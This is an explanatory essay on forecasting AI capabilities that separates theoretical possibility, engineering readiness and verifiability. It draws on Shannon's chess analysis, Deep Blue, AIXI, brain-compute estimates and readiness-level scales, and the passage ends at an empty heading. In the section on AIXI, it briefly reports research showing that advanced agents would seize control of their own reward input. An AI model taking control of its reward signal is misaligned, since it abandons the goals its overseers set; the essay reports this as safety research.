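# Theoretical feasibility, engineering readiness and verifiability in forecasts of AI capabilities

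## What does it mean to call an AI capability possible, buildable or checkable?

A forecast of AI capabilities is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do, usually with a date or a probability. The usual form is "AI will be able to do X by year Y", where X might be driving a taxi, translating a novel or proving a theorem. Researchers give such forecasts in surveys, companies write them into plans, and governments rely on them when deciding what to fund or regulate.

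A forecast that AI will be "able to" do X can mean two things. It may be a claim about theoretical feasibility, meaning that no law of physics, computation or mathematics rules X out, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. Or it may be a claim about engineering readiness, which is how close existing methods, data, hardware and money are to producing a working system. Some expert surveys use "feasible" to mean this kind of readiness, so readers can't tell from the word alone which claim a forecaster is making. Separately, a capability is verifiable if someone could actually run a test that reliably distinguishes systems that have it from systems that don't.

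Chess is a good example of how being possible, buildable and checkable differ, because its rules are exact and people have long forecast its future.

### Perfect chess

Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained why a machine could in principle play without error. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and every game ends because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. Shannon put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves. One could therefore, in principle, list every legal move and reply until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw, score those endings +1, −1 and 0 for White, and work backwards. A position is worth the highest value White can reach from it if White is to move, and the lowest value Black can reach if Black is to move. This gives every position an exact value, and a machine that always moves to the position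 with the best value for its side never gives up a win or draw it could have forced.

The trouble is the size of the tree. Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves in a typical position, hence roughly 10³ possibilities for one move by each side, and about 40 such pairs in a game. That makes (10³)⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. A machine that worked through a million lines a second would need, by Shannon's figure, over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The sum actually comes to about 10¹⁰⁶ years, but nothing turns on the difference.)

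Physical limits on speed and memory almost certainly prevent any computer from searching the whole game tree of chess. Perfect play may still be possible, because a perfect strategy exists and nobody has shown that finding it requires searching the whole tree. Many lines lead to the same positions, and Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10⁴³ positions. A proof that White can force some result must cover all of Black's replies, but only one good move for White at each turn. Researchers solved checkers from its starting position in 2007, though checkers has only about the square root of the number of positions in chess. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) lists chess on an n×n board among the games that take exponential time to solve, but that result describes how the time grows with the size of the board and gives no figure for the ordinary eight-by-eight one.

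None of this yields a date, but Elon Musk has predicted that chess would be "essentially fully solved (like checkers) within 10 years", as quoted in Outlook India's *Elon Musk forecasts full solution to chess within 10 years*. Emil Sutovsky, chief executive of the world chess federation FIDE, replied that even solving all positions with nine pieces could not yet be completed, according to Odisha TV. In September 2026 Musk predicted that chess would be fully solved "one day". Dornbusch (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* that in game theory, a game is "solved" only if someone can determine mathematically how it ends under perfect play from the initial position. Computers easily beat every human player, but they have not solved chess in this sense.

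An existence proof can be even less help to an engineer than Shannon's tree. Shannon changed the rules of chess so that a player may pass, then proved that White can at least draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position and has no winning move either. The proof doesn't show which move White should play. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019), a paper on arguments of this type, notes that the existence of a winning strategy need not imply much about how players with limited computing power would play.

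Suppose someone announced a program that played perfect chess. Winning games would not prove it, because a player can err and still win. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did this in 1997, in the second game of its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that chess players on the internet later found that Deep Blue had made a critical error late in the game and that Kasparov had resigned a drawn position. Long runs of draws between two strong programs would be no better as evidence. Shannon thought, from the record of master games, that perfect play probably leads to a draw, so the draws would be equally consistent with two perfect players and with two players who had the same blind spots.

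A chess engine's moves can be checked exactly near the end of a game. Tablebases are databases that hold the exact value of every position with few pieces left, currently up to seven. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts them with ordinary chess engines, which find strong moves in any position but mostly without an absolute guarantee of quality. Anyone can use a tablebase to grade an engine's endgame move by move, but no equivalent database exists for the rest of the game.

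Outsiders can still catch mistakes without one. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far above human level, on positions that must have the same value, such as a board without pawns and its mirror image. In 0.6% of 200,000 pawnless positions, the engine's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black, but after the move was made, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0%. A single contradiction shows that an evaluation is wrong somewhere, so outsiders could use these checks to refute a claim of perfect chess. For now, they could not confirm such a claim, because an engine can pass any number of checks and still be wrong elsewhere.

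### Beating the world champion

Shannon regarded perfect chess as impractical and legal chess as trivial, so he aimed for "a tolerably good game". In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. Simon badly misjudged the engineering, but it was always fairly easy to say what would count as success.

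In 1980 computer chess enthusiasts set up the $100,000 Fredkin Prize. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, it would go to the creator of the first computer to defeat the world champion under standard tournament conditions. In 1984 a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever do so, according to Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Shannon's argument had left no mathematical obstacle, but the engineering was still uncertain. The prize's condition already provided a test for success.

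Deep Blue could evaluate about 200 million positions a second. In May 1997 it won the six-game match 3.5–2.5. IBM's *Deep Blue* records that the machine was the first computer to beat a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls. Its three creators then collected the Fredkin Prize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

How much the match verified depends on the wording of the claim. It decisively verified that a computer could beat the world champion in a match, but six games against one man were weak evidence about chess players in general. Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, denied that it verified the stronger claim that the machine now played better than the best humans. They thought Kasparov had played better but failed to convert his chances, and that other grandmasters with different styles might have given Deep Blue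 trouble.

### How the claims relate

If a sound test has shown that a system has a capability, then somebody has built that system, and nothing in physics or mathematics forbids the capability. The reverse implications don't hold. Perfect chess is possible, but nobody knows how to build a system that plays it. A system can also exist before anyone has verified what it can do. In April 1997, the machine that would beat Kasparov was presumably close to finished, but most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six.

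Passing a test shows a real capability only if the test is sound. In the nineteenth century, audiences watched Maelzel's Chess Automaton play good chess, apparently by machine, while a human master sat inside it. In 1997 Kasparov suggested that people might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves, and complained that IBM had not given him the complete printouts he had asked for. He offered no proof, and Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the move he found most suspicious to an unusually long search, about 15 minutes instead of the normal three. But the dispute shows that people have to trust the conditions of even a test as simple as a chess match.

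Whether a capability can be checked is a separate question from whether it is possible or buildable, so a machine that nobody has built may be checkable and one that runs on a laptop may not be. The table includes Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, because all three claims hold in full for it. Players can tell who can win by writing the size of each pile in binary, one above the other. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses against correct play. Westinghouse built a machine that played by this rule, and anyone can check its moves with pencil and paper.

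| Capability | Possible in principle? | Built? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Nim | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a short calculation |
| Perfect chess with at most seven pieces left | Yes | Yes | Yes, move by move |
| Beating the world champion in a match | Yes | Since 1997 | Yes, by playing the match |
| Judging any chess position better than a grandmaster | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Perfect chess from the first move | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No | Not at present |

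A capability is verifiable when a good enough test for it exists, and verified when a system has passed that test. Beating the world chess champion was verifiable in 1980 but was not verified until 1997. A forecaster who calls a capability verifiable is therefore not claiming that any system has it.

Claims that a capability is possible, buildable or checkable are often mixed with other questions, including cost and reliability. Shannon distinguished machines that were "theoretical possibilities" from those worth considering "from the economic point of view", and a system may do a job at a price that nobody would pay. On reliability, Edgar Allan Poe argued that Maelzel's automaton must have a man inside because it sometimes lost. He assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally. Shannon called this a clear non sequitur, and it would be an equally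 bad argument about Deep Blue, which won two of its six games, drew three and lost one.

Release and adoption come later, if at all. IBM retired Deep Blue to the Smithsonian after the match, and Kasparov wrote weeks afterwards that no other program could correctly evaluate the critical position from game two. Someone who correctly forecast that a computer would beat the champion by 1997 would still have been wrong to forecast that every club player would own such a computer by then. Computer training did spread among players later, and IBM's history gives the wider availability of such tools as the main reason for India's many chess stars. This spread depended on access and habit as much as on the programs' playing strength.

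### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Claiming that a system reaches human level also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. When Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1997, he was the only person in the baseline, which is roughly what Schaeffer and Plaat objected to.

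A modern AI model is usually tested inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so the score reflects both the model and the harness. Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of, through prompts, tools, time and further training. Chess engines show why it matters. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many positions before giving an evaluation, the number of inconsistencies fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, with the same underlying network. After Deep Blue lost the first game of its 1997 match, Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked on it, was convinced it could play much better, and it did so in the next game.

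A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. For example, a match against a human champion can no longer rank the leading chess engines, because all of them would win.

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide how a forecasting question or a bet is settled. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* describes how the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no chess computer would beat him within ten years, and won in 1978 by defeating a program named CHESS 4.7. The bet was limited to one opponent and ten years, so it could be settled without establishing whether a computer would ever beat him. The wording of such criteria also has to be precise. Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov at tournament speed in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2, so anyone betting on when a computer would "beat the world champion" needed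 to know whether one game was enough.

### Typical mistakes

Forecasters sometimes read possibility as a date. Musk's ten years for solving chess had no support in the fact that a solution exists.

A demonstration does not always show engineering readiness, though some people treat it as if it does. In 1914 the inventor Torres y Quevedo had a machine that could force checkmate with king and rook against a lone king. It brought a machine that could play a full game of chess hardly any closer, because that ending needs only a short list of explicit rules.

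Conversely, a system may have a capability that no test result has shown. A machine passes the Turing test if a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Müller points out in *Philosophy of AI* that passing may be enough to show intelligence, but that a person who cannot type would fail.

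## How can a capability be shown possible before anyone can build it?

Shannon could prove that a perfect way to play chess exists because the game has exact rules and always ends. Driving, translation and scientific research have no such rules, so anyone who wants to show that a machine could do them has to argue from the laws of physics or point to something in nature that already does them.

### Designing within known law

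Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, used the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of devices that physical law permits but nobody yet has the tools to make. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering*, this kind of design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as ordinary design does.

Since nobody is about to build the device, it doesn't have to be cheap or efficient, and the designer can leave wide safety margins. If the strength of a material is uncertain by a factor of ten, the designer assumes the lowest value and makes the part thicker. The resulting machine may be far worse than what engineers eventually build, but the claim is only that some machine of this kind would work. The margins protect that claim against errors in the numbers, but not against an effect the designer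 has overlooked.

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics allow all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fit on the head of a pin. A pinhead magnified 25,000 times would have the area of all the encyclopaedia's pages, so the print must shrink by that factor. The smallest dots the eye can make out on a page would then each be about 32 atoms across and cover about a thousand atoms, which is ample for marks that a reader only has to tell apart. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014, *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Communications of the ACM).

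They cite three other precedents. Students of spaceflight worked out what physical law allowed well before the first satellite. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, published in 1903, gives a rocket's gain in speed as v ln(m₀/m₁), where v is the exhaust speed and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after burning its fuel. With exhaust at 4 kilometres a second, a rocket must start at 7.4 times its final mass to gain 8 kilometres a second, roughly orbital speed. Gravity and air resistance make the real requirement higher. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do, several years before anyone worked out how to build them. From the 1980s, researchers devised algorithms and error correction for quantum computers that nobody could yet build.

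These cases all turned out well, so they can't show how often such arguments succeed. Drexler's own main project, a 1992 book on machinery that would build products molecule by molecule, has not yet led to a working factory of that kind.

### Agents that exist only on paper

Muehlhauser and Hibbard extended exploratory engineering to AI and acknowledged that this stretched Drexler's definition a little. They wanted to predict the behavior and dangers of broad classes of future AI agents from the agents' mathematical structure alone. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent.

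AIXI considers every computable way the universe might be. Each possible universe gets a prior weight that roughly halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so simpler universes count for more. The agent updates these weights by Bayes' theorem as observations come in. It works through the consequences of each possible action in each universe and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The procedure resembles Shannon's search of the whole chess tree, but it covers every computable universe instead of a single game.

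Shannon's tree is enormous but finite, whereas AIXI needs infinite computation because it weights possible universes as Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction does. Hirahara and Nanashima note in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that no algorithm can carry out Solomonoff's method in a finite number of steps. No computer of any size could run AIXI, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard place it outside exploratory engineering. They include variants that assume an environment with a finite amount of information, because a computer could in principle run those.

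Computability is a weak requirement, though. A full search of the chess tree is computable, but almost certainly beyond any physical machine. The computable variants of AIXI therefore don't show by themselves that a generally intelligent agent could exist in this universe. Researchers have got a rough approximation of AIXI to play Pac-Man and other simple games, but some experts doubt that approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI.

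The theoretical agents are more useful for working out what would happen if somebody built something like them. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of advanced agent would take control of their reward input, much as laboratory rats pressed a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits and stopped eating. A year later Hibbard described conditions under which an agent would not do this. Both results hold even if nobody ever learns how to build such an agent.

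### The brain as an existence proof

A different argument starts from a working example. Written out, it has four premises:

1. People can do the task.
2. They do it with their brains and bodies, which are physical systems, and nothing non-physical contributes.
3. A computer could reproduce whatever matters in the brain's working for doing the task.
4. The computation required is small enough for a computer that people could physically make.

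It follows that a machine could do the task as well as people do. The argument covers only what people can already do. It doesn't support the possibility of perfect chess, for example, because no human plays it.

Few AI researchers dispute that the brain is a physical system. Whether a computer could think as a brain does is more contentious. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that human thought may be something no ordinary computer can carry out. Someone who agrees with Penrose can still accept that an artificial object could think, since brains consist of common materials, but that object might have to be something other than a digital computer.

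Most people in the current debate take the first three premises for granted. The sceptics discussed below accept them explicitly, but quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread." The brain came from a very long evolutionary search followed by years of growth and learning, and the four premises leave open whether engineers can find a shortcut.

### From the brain to a number

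The last premise needs an estimate of how much computation the brain's abilities require. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating this. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two floating-point numbers, the kind computers use for scientific work. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

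Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate that models the brain's mechanisms. Signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to capture what matters about each crossing, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another method scales up from parts of the nervous system that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina. Carlsmith trusts it less because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.

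Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every FLOP requires at least one erasure, the brain can't perform more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but thinks the true compute requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit.

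Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. Carlsmith warns readers not to rely heavily on these numbers, being a philosopher by training and having consulted experts who may have leaned towards low estimates. Still, a possibility argument only has to show that some amount of computing power is enough, which is easier than showing that it is necessary. In 2020 a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer could reach 4 × 10¹⁷. If Carlsmith's best guess was right, computers with enough raw speed to match a human brain already existed, though they would also have needed enough memory and fast enough connections.

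They would also have needed the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. Earlier forecasters had often based their dates for human-level AI mainly on hardware. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) recalls that in 1999 Ray Kurzweil put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, projected the growth of computing power and arrived at 2029. Kurzweil knew software was a separate problem and made further arguments about it.

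Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the software problem as well. Machine-learning researchers produce software by training, which means running a system repeatedly and adjusting it. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Cotra's forecast, known as "biological anchors", therefore estimates how much computation it would take to train a system that runs on roughly as much computation as a brain.

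Biological estimates of the computation needed differ widely. A brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the billion or so seconds of a person's first thirty years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra estimates that all nervous systems over the course of evolution performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Other estimates in the forecast lie between these two and extrapolate from how much training existing neural networks need. To turn any of these estimates into a year, Cotra also had to estimate how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast training methods would improve and how much someone would spend.

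| Step | Kind of claim | What makes it uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| People's brains do the task | Observation | Little |
| About 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software | Possibility in principle | Neuroscience; plausible estimates run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Training with a given amount of computation would produce that software | Engineering | Which anchor applies; they run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP |
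| Somebody will be able and willing to pay for it by a given year | Economics | Prices, budgets and better methods |

The third step introduces the assumption about engineering, and it is much more uncertain than Carlsmith's estimate. A child's brain shows that some learning process can succeed with 10²⁴ FLOP, but not that researchers have such a process. According to Erdil, the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023, yet the resulting systems still fell short of people in many domains. Erdil concludes that in those domains the brain's learning algorithm was still better than the ones researchers were using.

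### The claim that learning is intractable

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments that language models are inherently limited by what each would have to mean in the theory of computation. A sceptic may hold that human-level language is uncomputable, that computing it would take impossibly long, that language models lack the capacity to represent it, or that it isn't computation at all. Comparisons with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding ones, are about capacity, because an n-gram model cannot add two arbitrary integers. But a surprising number of the arguments are about learnability. Sceptics who make them accept that a suitable program may exist but deny that a model could learn it from a feasible amount of data.

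*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof of this. The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. Each data point pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and is drawn from a probability distribution D. Situations are strings of n ones and zeros, and behaviours are also strings of ones and zeros, but their length can vary. For each situation s, a subset Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like.

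Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the chance of hitting a human-like behaviour by picking one at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success is subject to the same kind of limit. These requirements are deliberately very weak, yet by the theorem no tractable method can meet them, where "tractable" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

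The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw samples that pair a string of n bits with a single bit, and knows that either a short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must determine which is true. Hirahara proved a result in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* which implies that this puzzle is NP-hard. That makes it at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

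Suppose Dr. Ingenia did have a fast learning method. Someone could take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, call the long strings "situations" and the single bits "behaviours", and feed the samples to her method. They would test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat the process many times and keep the best program. If a perfect predictor exists, the method will, by assumption, find a program that does noticeably better than chance. If none exists, every program it finds will score about 50%. The best program's score would therefore show which case holds, and the whole procedure would be fast. Since the puzzle has no fast solution, Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

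Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may impress people but doesn't come close to a human mind. They add that building a mind piece by piece won't help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable too. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a later article that relies on the theorem, puts it more vividly by saying that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning.

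### Is human behaviour the worst case?

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof is about the wrong distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a description of what people do, but the proof lets D be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour would not necessarily learn all of those distributions, so it is not guaranteed to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

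Guerzhoy points out the problem that the proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, would prove that no machine can learn to label those photographs. Neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. The argument would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

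If the theorem is about learning any distribution, it is correct, but it implies only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns the worst case. It means that no fast method solves every instance of the problem, assuming the usual conjectures. A particular instance may still be easy, so showing that it is hard requires examining that instance. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Satisfiability is hard in general, but if the formula is a list of conditions that each involve only two variables, a computer can solve it quickly, even when the list is very long.

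Human behaviour has plenty of structure for a learner to exploit. For instance, human chess moves nearly always follow the rules. Learning methods also have built-in preferences for some patterns over others, called inductive biases. Convolutional networks, the type that first did well on ImageNet, have biases that suit natural images. No bias suits every possible distribution, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that suits human behaviour.

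Two answers can be drawn from the original paper. The first is that its assumptions are so generous to Dr. Ingenia that the real task can only be harder. Guerzhoy responds that the assumptions are generous about data and methods but may be harsh about the distribution, since they require success on distributions that have nothing to do with people. The second answer is that people can carry out any computation with pen and paper, so their behaviour might be as varied as the proof needs. For example, a person could work through a cryptographic function by hand, and nobody knows how to learn such functions from their inputs and outputs.

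Guerzhoy doubts that this rescues the theorem. If the data include the person's intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. Without them, the problem becomes artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. And an AI system that couldn't guess the output of a cryptographic function would be no worse than a human without pen and paper. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeats the theorem's conclusion but doesn't address the objection.

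Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems don't clear even the low bar of beating chance, and that any that look human-like stop doing so under rigorous tests. But language models predict what people write far better than random guessing, and a system can fail many rigorous tests and still beat chance. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so no finite set of results could refute it. For the same reason, it doesn't show how hard learning is for situations as complex as those people face, just as the result on n×n chess doesn't show how hard chess is on the ordinary board.

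Guerzhoy's objection to the proof succeeds, but it doesn't show that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. A suitable inductive bias may exist without anyone ever finding it.

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from the existence of people. If physical processes cannot efficiently produce beings with human-level language, then either humans emerged by an astronomically lucky accident or the standard conjectures about hard problems are wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that every way of producing such beings is intractable. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues' narrower claim about learning from examples of behaviour, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour.

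### From possibility to a date

None of the possibility arguments includes a date by which the capability will be built. Sputnik flew 54 years after Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation, and the tiny Bible came 48 years after Feynman's lecture. Working computers followed Turing's analysis within several years. No machine yet plays perfect chess, although the argument that one could dates from 1950.

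Erdil nevertheless thinks that reasoning from first principles, including from the example of the brain, beats extrapolation for some forecasts. Extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting how fast AI will improve at things it can already do a little, but it works badly for things AI can't do at all, because there is no trend to extend. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were among the most prominent uses of AI by 2025.

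Erdil makes the same complaint about an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the estimate that existing language models could affect about 20% of work, and assumed that automation would be profitable in 23% of those cases. Erdil accepts this as a forecast for better versions of the same systems, but expects systems that can do quite different work within ten years.

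Erdil's own calculation shows what is needed to estimate a probability from the brain. Erdil argues that a neural network could match the brain at a cognitive task if it had 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run, 10²⁴ FLOP to train, as much data as a person sees while growing up, and a good enough learning algorithm. By 2025 developers had the first three for most tasks. Erdil uses evolution to set an upper limit on the computation needed to find the algorithm. Thermodynamics implies that evolution can't have done more than about 10⁴⁵ FLOP of useful computation, so a search of that size should be enough.

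To turn this into a forecast, Erdil assumed that each tenfold increase in computation between the amount spent so far and 10⁴⁵ FLOP was equally likely to yield the algorithm. If researchers had already spent 10³⁰ FLOP, 15 such increases remained. Erdil expected the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 and give a 20% chance. Halving this to allow for errors in the model gives 10%. Erdil thought the true figure was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

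Evolution supports the upper limit, but not the assumption that every tenfold increase is equally promising. If the search were sure to succeed by 10³⁵ FLOP, the same arithmetic would give 60% before the halving. The year 2030 comes from a projection of how fast spending on computation will grow, not from the brain, so even this forecast from first principles relies on extrapolation for its date.

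## How do forecasters judge whether engineers could build it now?

Erdil had to guess how close researchers were to a good enough learning algorithm, because nobody knows how to measure that. Forecasters can do better for a particular technology by using a readiness scale to grade the evidence that it already works, or by asking people who build AI systems how soon a given task will be feasible.

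### Readiness levels

NASA introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs) to describe how mature a technology is, and the European Commission and many defence agencies later adopted them. A technology moves up the nine levels mainly by working in more realistic surroundings. Levels 1 to 4 cover work in the laboratory, levels 5 and 6 cover work in realistic or simulated conditions, and levels 7 to 9 cover work in the place of actual use. The middle column below roughly follows the AI version of the levels in *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), and the right-hand column applies the levels to an imaginary robot that picks ripe tomatoes.

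| Level | What someone must have shown | Tomato robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, without experiments | A paper argues that colour and shape reveal ripeness |
| 2 | A concept, with first experiments on sample or synthetic data | A model sorts computer-drawn tomatoes |
| 3 | Proof of principle on benchmarks, with defined measures | The model does well on a public set of photographs |
| 4 | Components that work together under controlled conditions | Camera, model and arm pick tomatoes in the laboratory |
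| 5 | Success on real, representative data | The model handles pictures from working greenhouses |
| 6 | A demonstration within a larger workflow, to people outside the research team | Growers watch the robot work in a trial greenhouse |
| 7 | A prototype in the place of actual use | A commercial farm runs a pilot |
| 8 | A complete system that meets all its requirements | The finished robot has any safety certificate it needs |
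| 9 | Sustained operation, with monitoring and maintenance | Farms use it for years while the maker watches for falling accuracy |

A record score on a public benchmark, which is what most AI news is about, counts as evidence for level 3.

Lavin and colleagues wrote a version for machine learning with ten levels, starting at level 0 for pure theory. A panel from several disciplines reviews the work before it moves up a level. A project can also return to a lower level, which is called a "switchback". For example, if a company replaces the model in a system that customers already use, the new model starts at whatever level its own evidence supports. Outsiders can seldom apply this version because it relies on internal documents that they don't see.

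The ordinary readiness scale works less well for AI than for machinery. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A target-recognition system might perform very well in clear weather but badly in fog. Mechanical parts usually fail in ways that engineers can predict and repeat, so one successful field trial is better evidence of reliability for a mechanical part than for a neural network.

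Browne and Bailey, who write about military systems, would therefore make every AI system pass five further checks, on alignment with its commanders' aims, evidence of reliability, governance, data and the readiness of its human users. Vasquez and colleagues report that some commercially mature systems at TRL 9 score only level 1 on a scale with such checks. Such a scale is useful to an army deciding what to deploy, but it is a weaker measure of engineering readiness, since engineers may know how to build a system that an army shouldn't trust.

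### How general is the claim?

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues adapted the nine technology readiness levels to AI as part of AI Watch, a European Commission project. They argued that a readiness level is meaningless unless it specifies how general the technology is meant to be. In their charts of readiness against generality, only narrow applications reach the top levels.

The readiness level depends on the exact claim, as driverless taxis show. The claim that a car can carry passengers without a driver in mapped parts of certain cities deserves level 9, because companies have sold such rides to the public for years and monitor their cars constantly. The claim that a car can drive itself wherever and whenever a competent person could gets level 6 at most, even though the cars are the same. Level 7 would require a driverless prototype that works across that whole range, including unmapped mountain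 roads in snow, and nobody has run one.

Vasquez and colleagues grade each project at the level of generality its developers claim for it. A project with modest claims can therefore outrank an ambitious one that has produced better results.

Large language models make the rule harder to apply because one model has thousands of uses. A chatbot with millions of users is at level 9 for answering everyday questions. A proposal to run a company's accounts with the same model starts near the bottom, because under Vasquez and colleagues' rules the readiness of existing components doesn't carry over to a new project. A low level is a poor guide to the time remaining in such cases, because the hardest part already exists and the project may go from level 2 to level 7 in weeks.

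### The weakest part decides

Readiness has several dimensions, such as the quality of the data, the legal right to use it and the maturity of the algorithm. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues rate overall readiness by the lowest of them. Lavin and colleagues apply the same rule to components, so a pipeline that joins a proven model at level 9 to a new one at level 4 is at level 4.

In Vasquez and colleagues' version, the level is

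min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ).

Here ℓ is the level, from 1 to 9, that the evidence supports. Each c is a cap for one of six dimensions. It is 9 if the project's description mentions no deficiency in that dimension, and 6 or 4 if it mentions one, depending on its severity. ρ is 7 if the application is in a regulated field and no certificate is stated, and 9 otherwise.

Taking the minimum makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a system, because excellent data can't make up for an algorithm that doesn't work. It is less useful to a forecaster. One project may be stuck at level 4 because its owners lack permission to use some medical records, and another because no known algorithm does the job. The first could advance as soon as permission is granted, while the second might wait for decades. The levels also give only the order of the steps, not how long each one takes.

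### Can software assign the levels?

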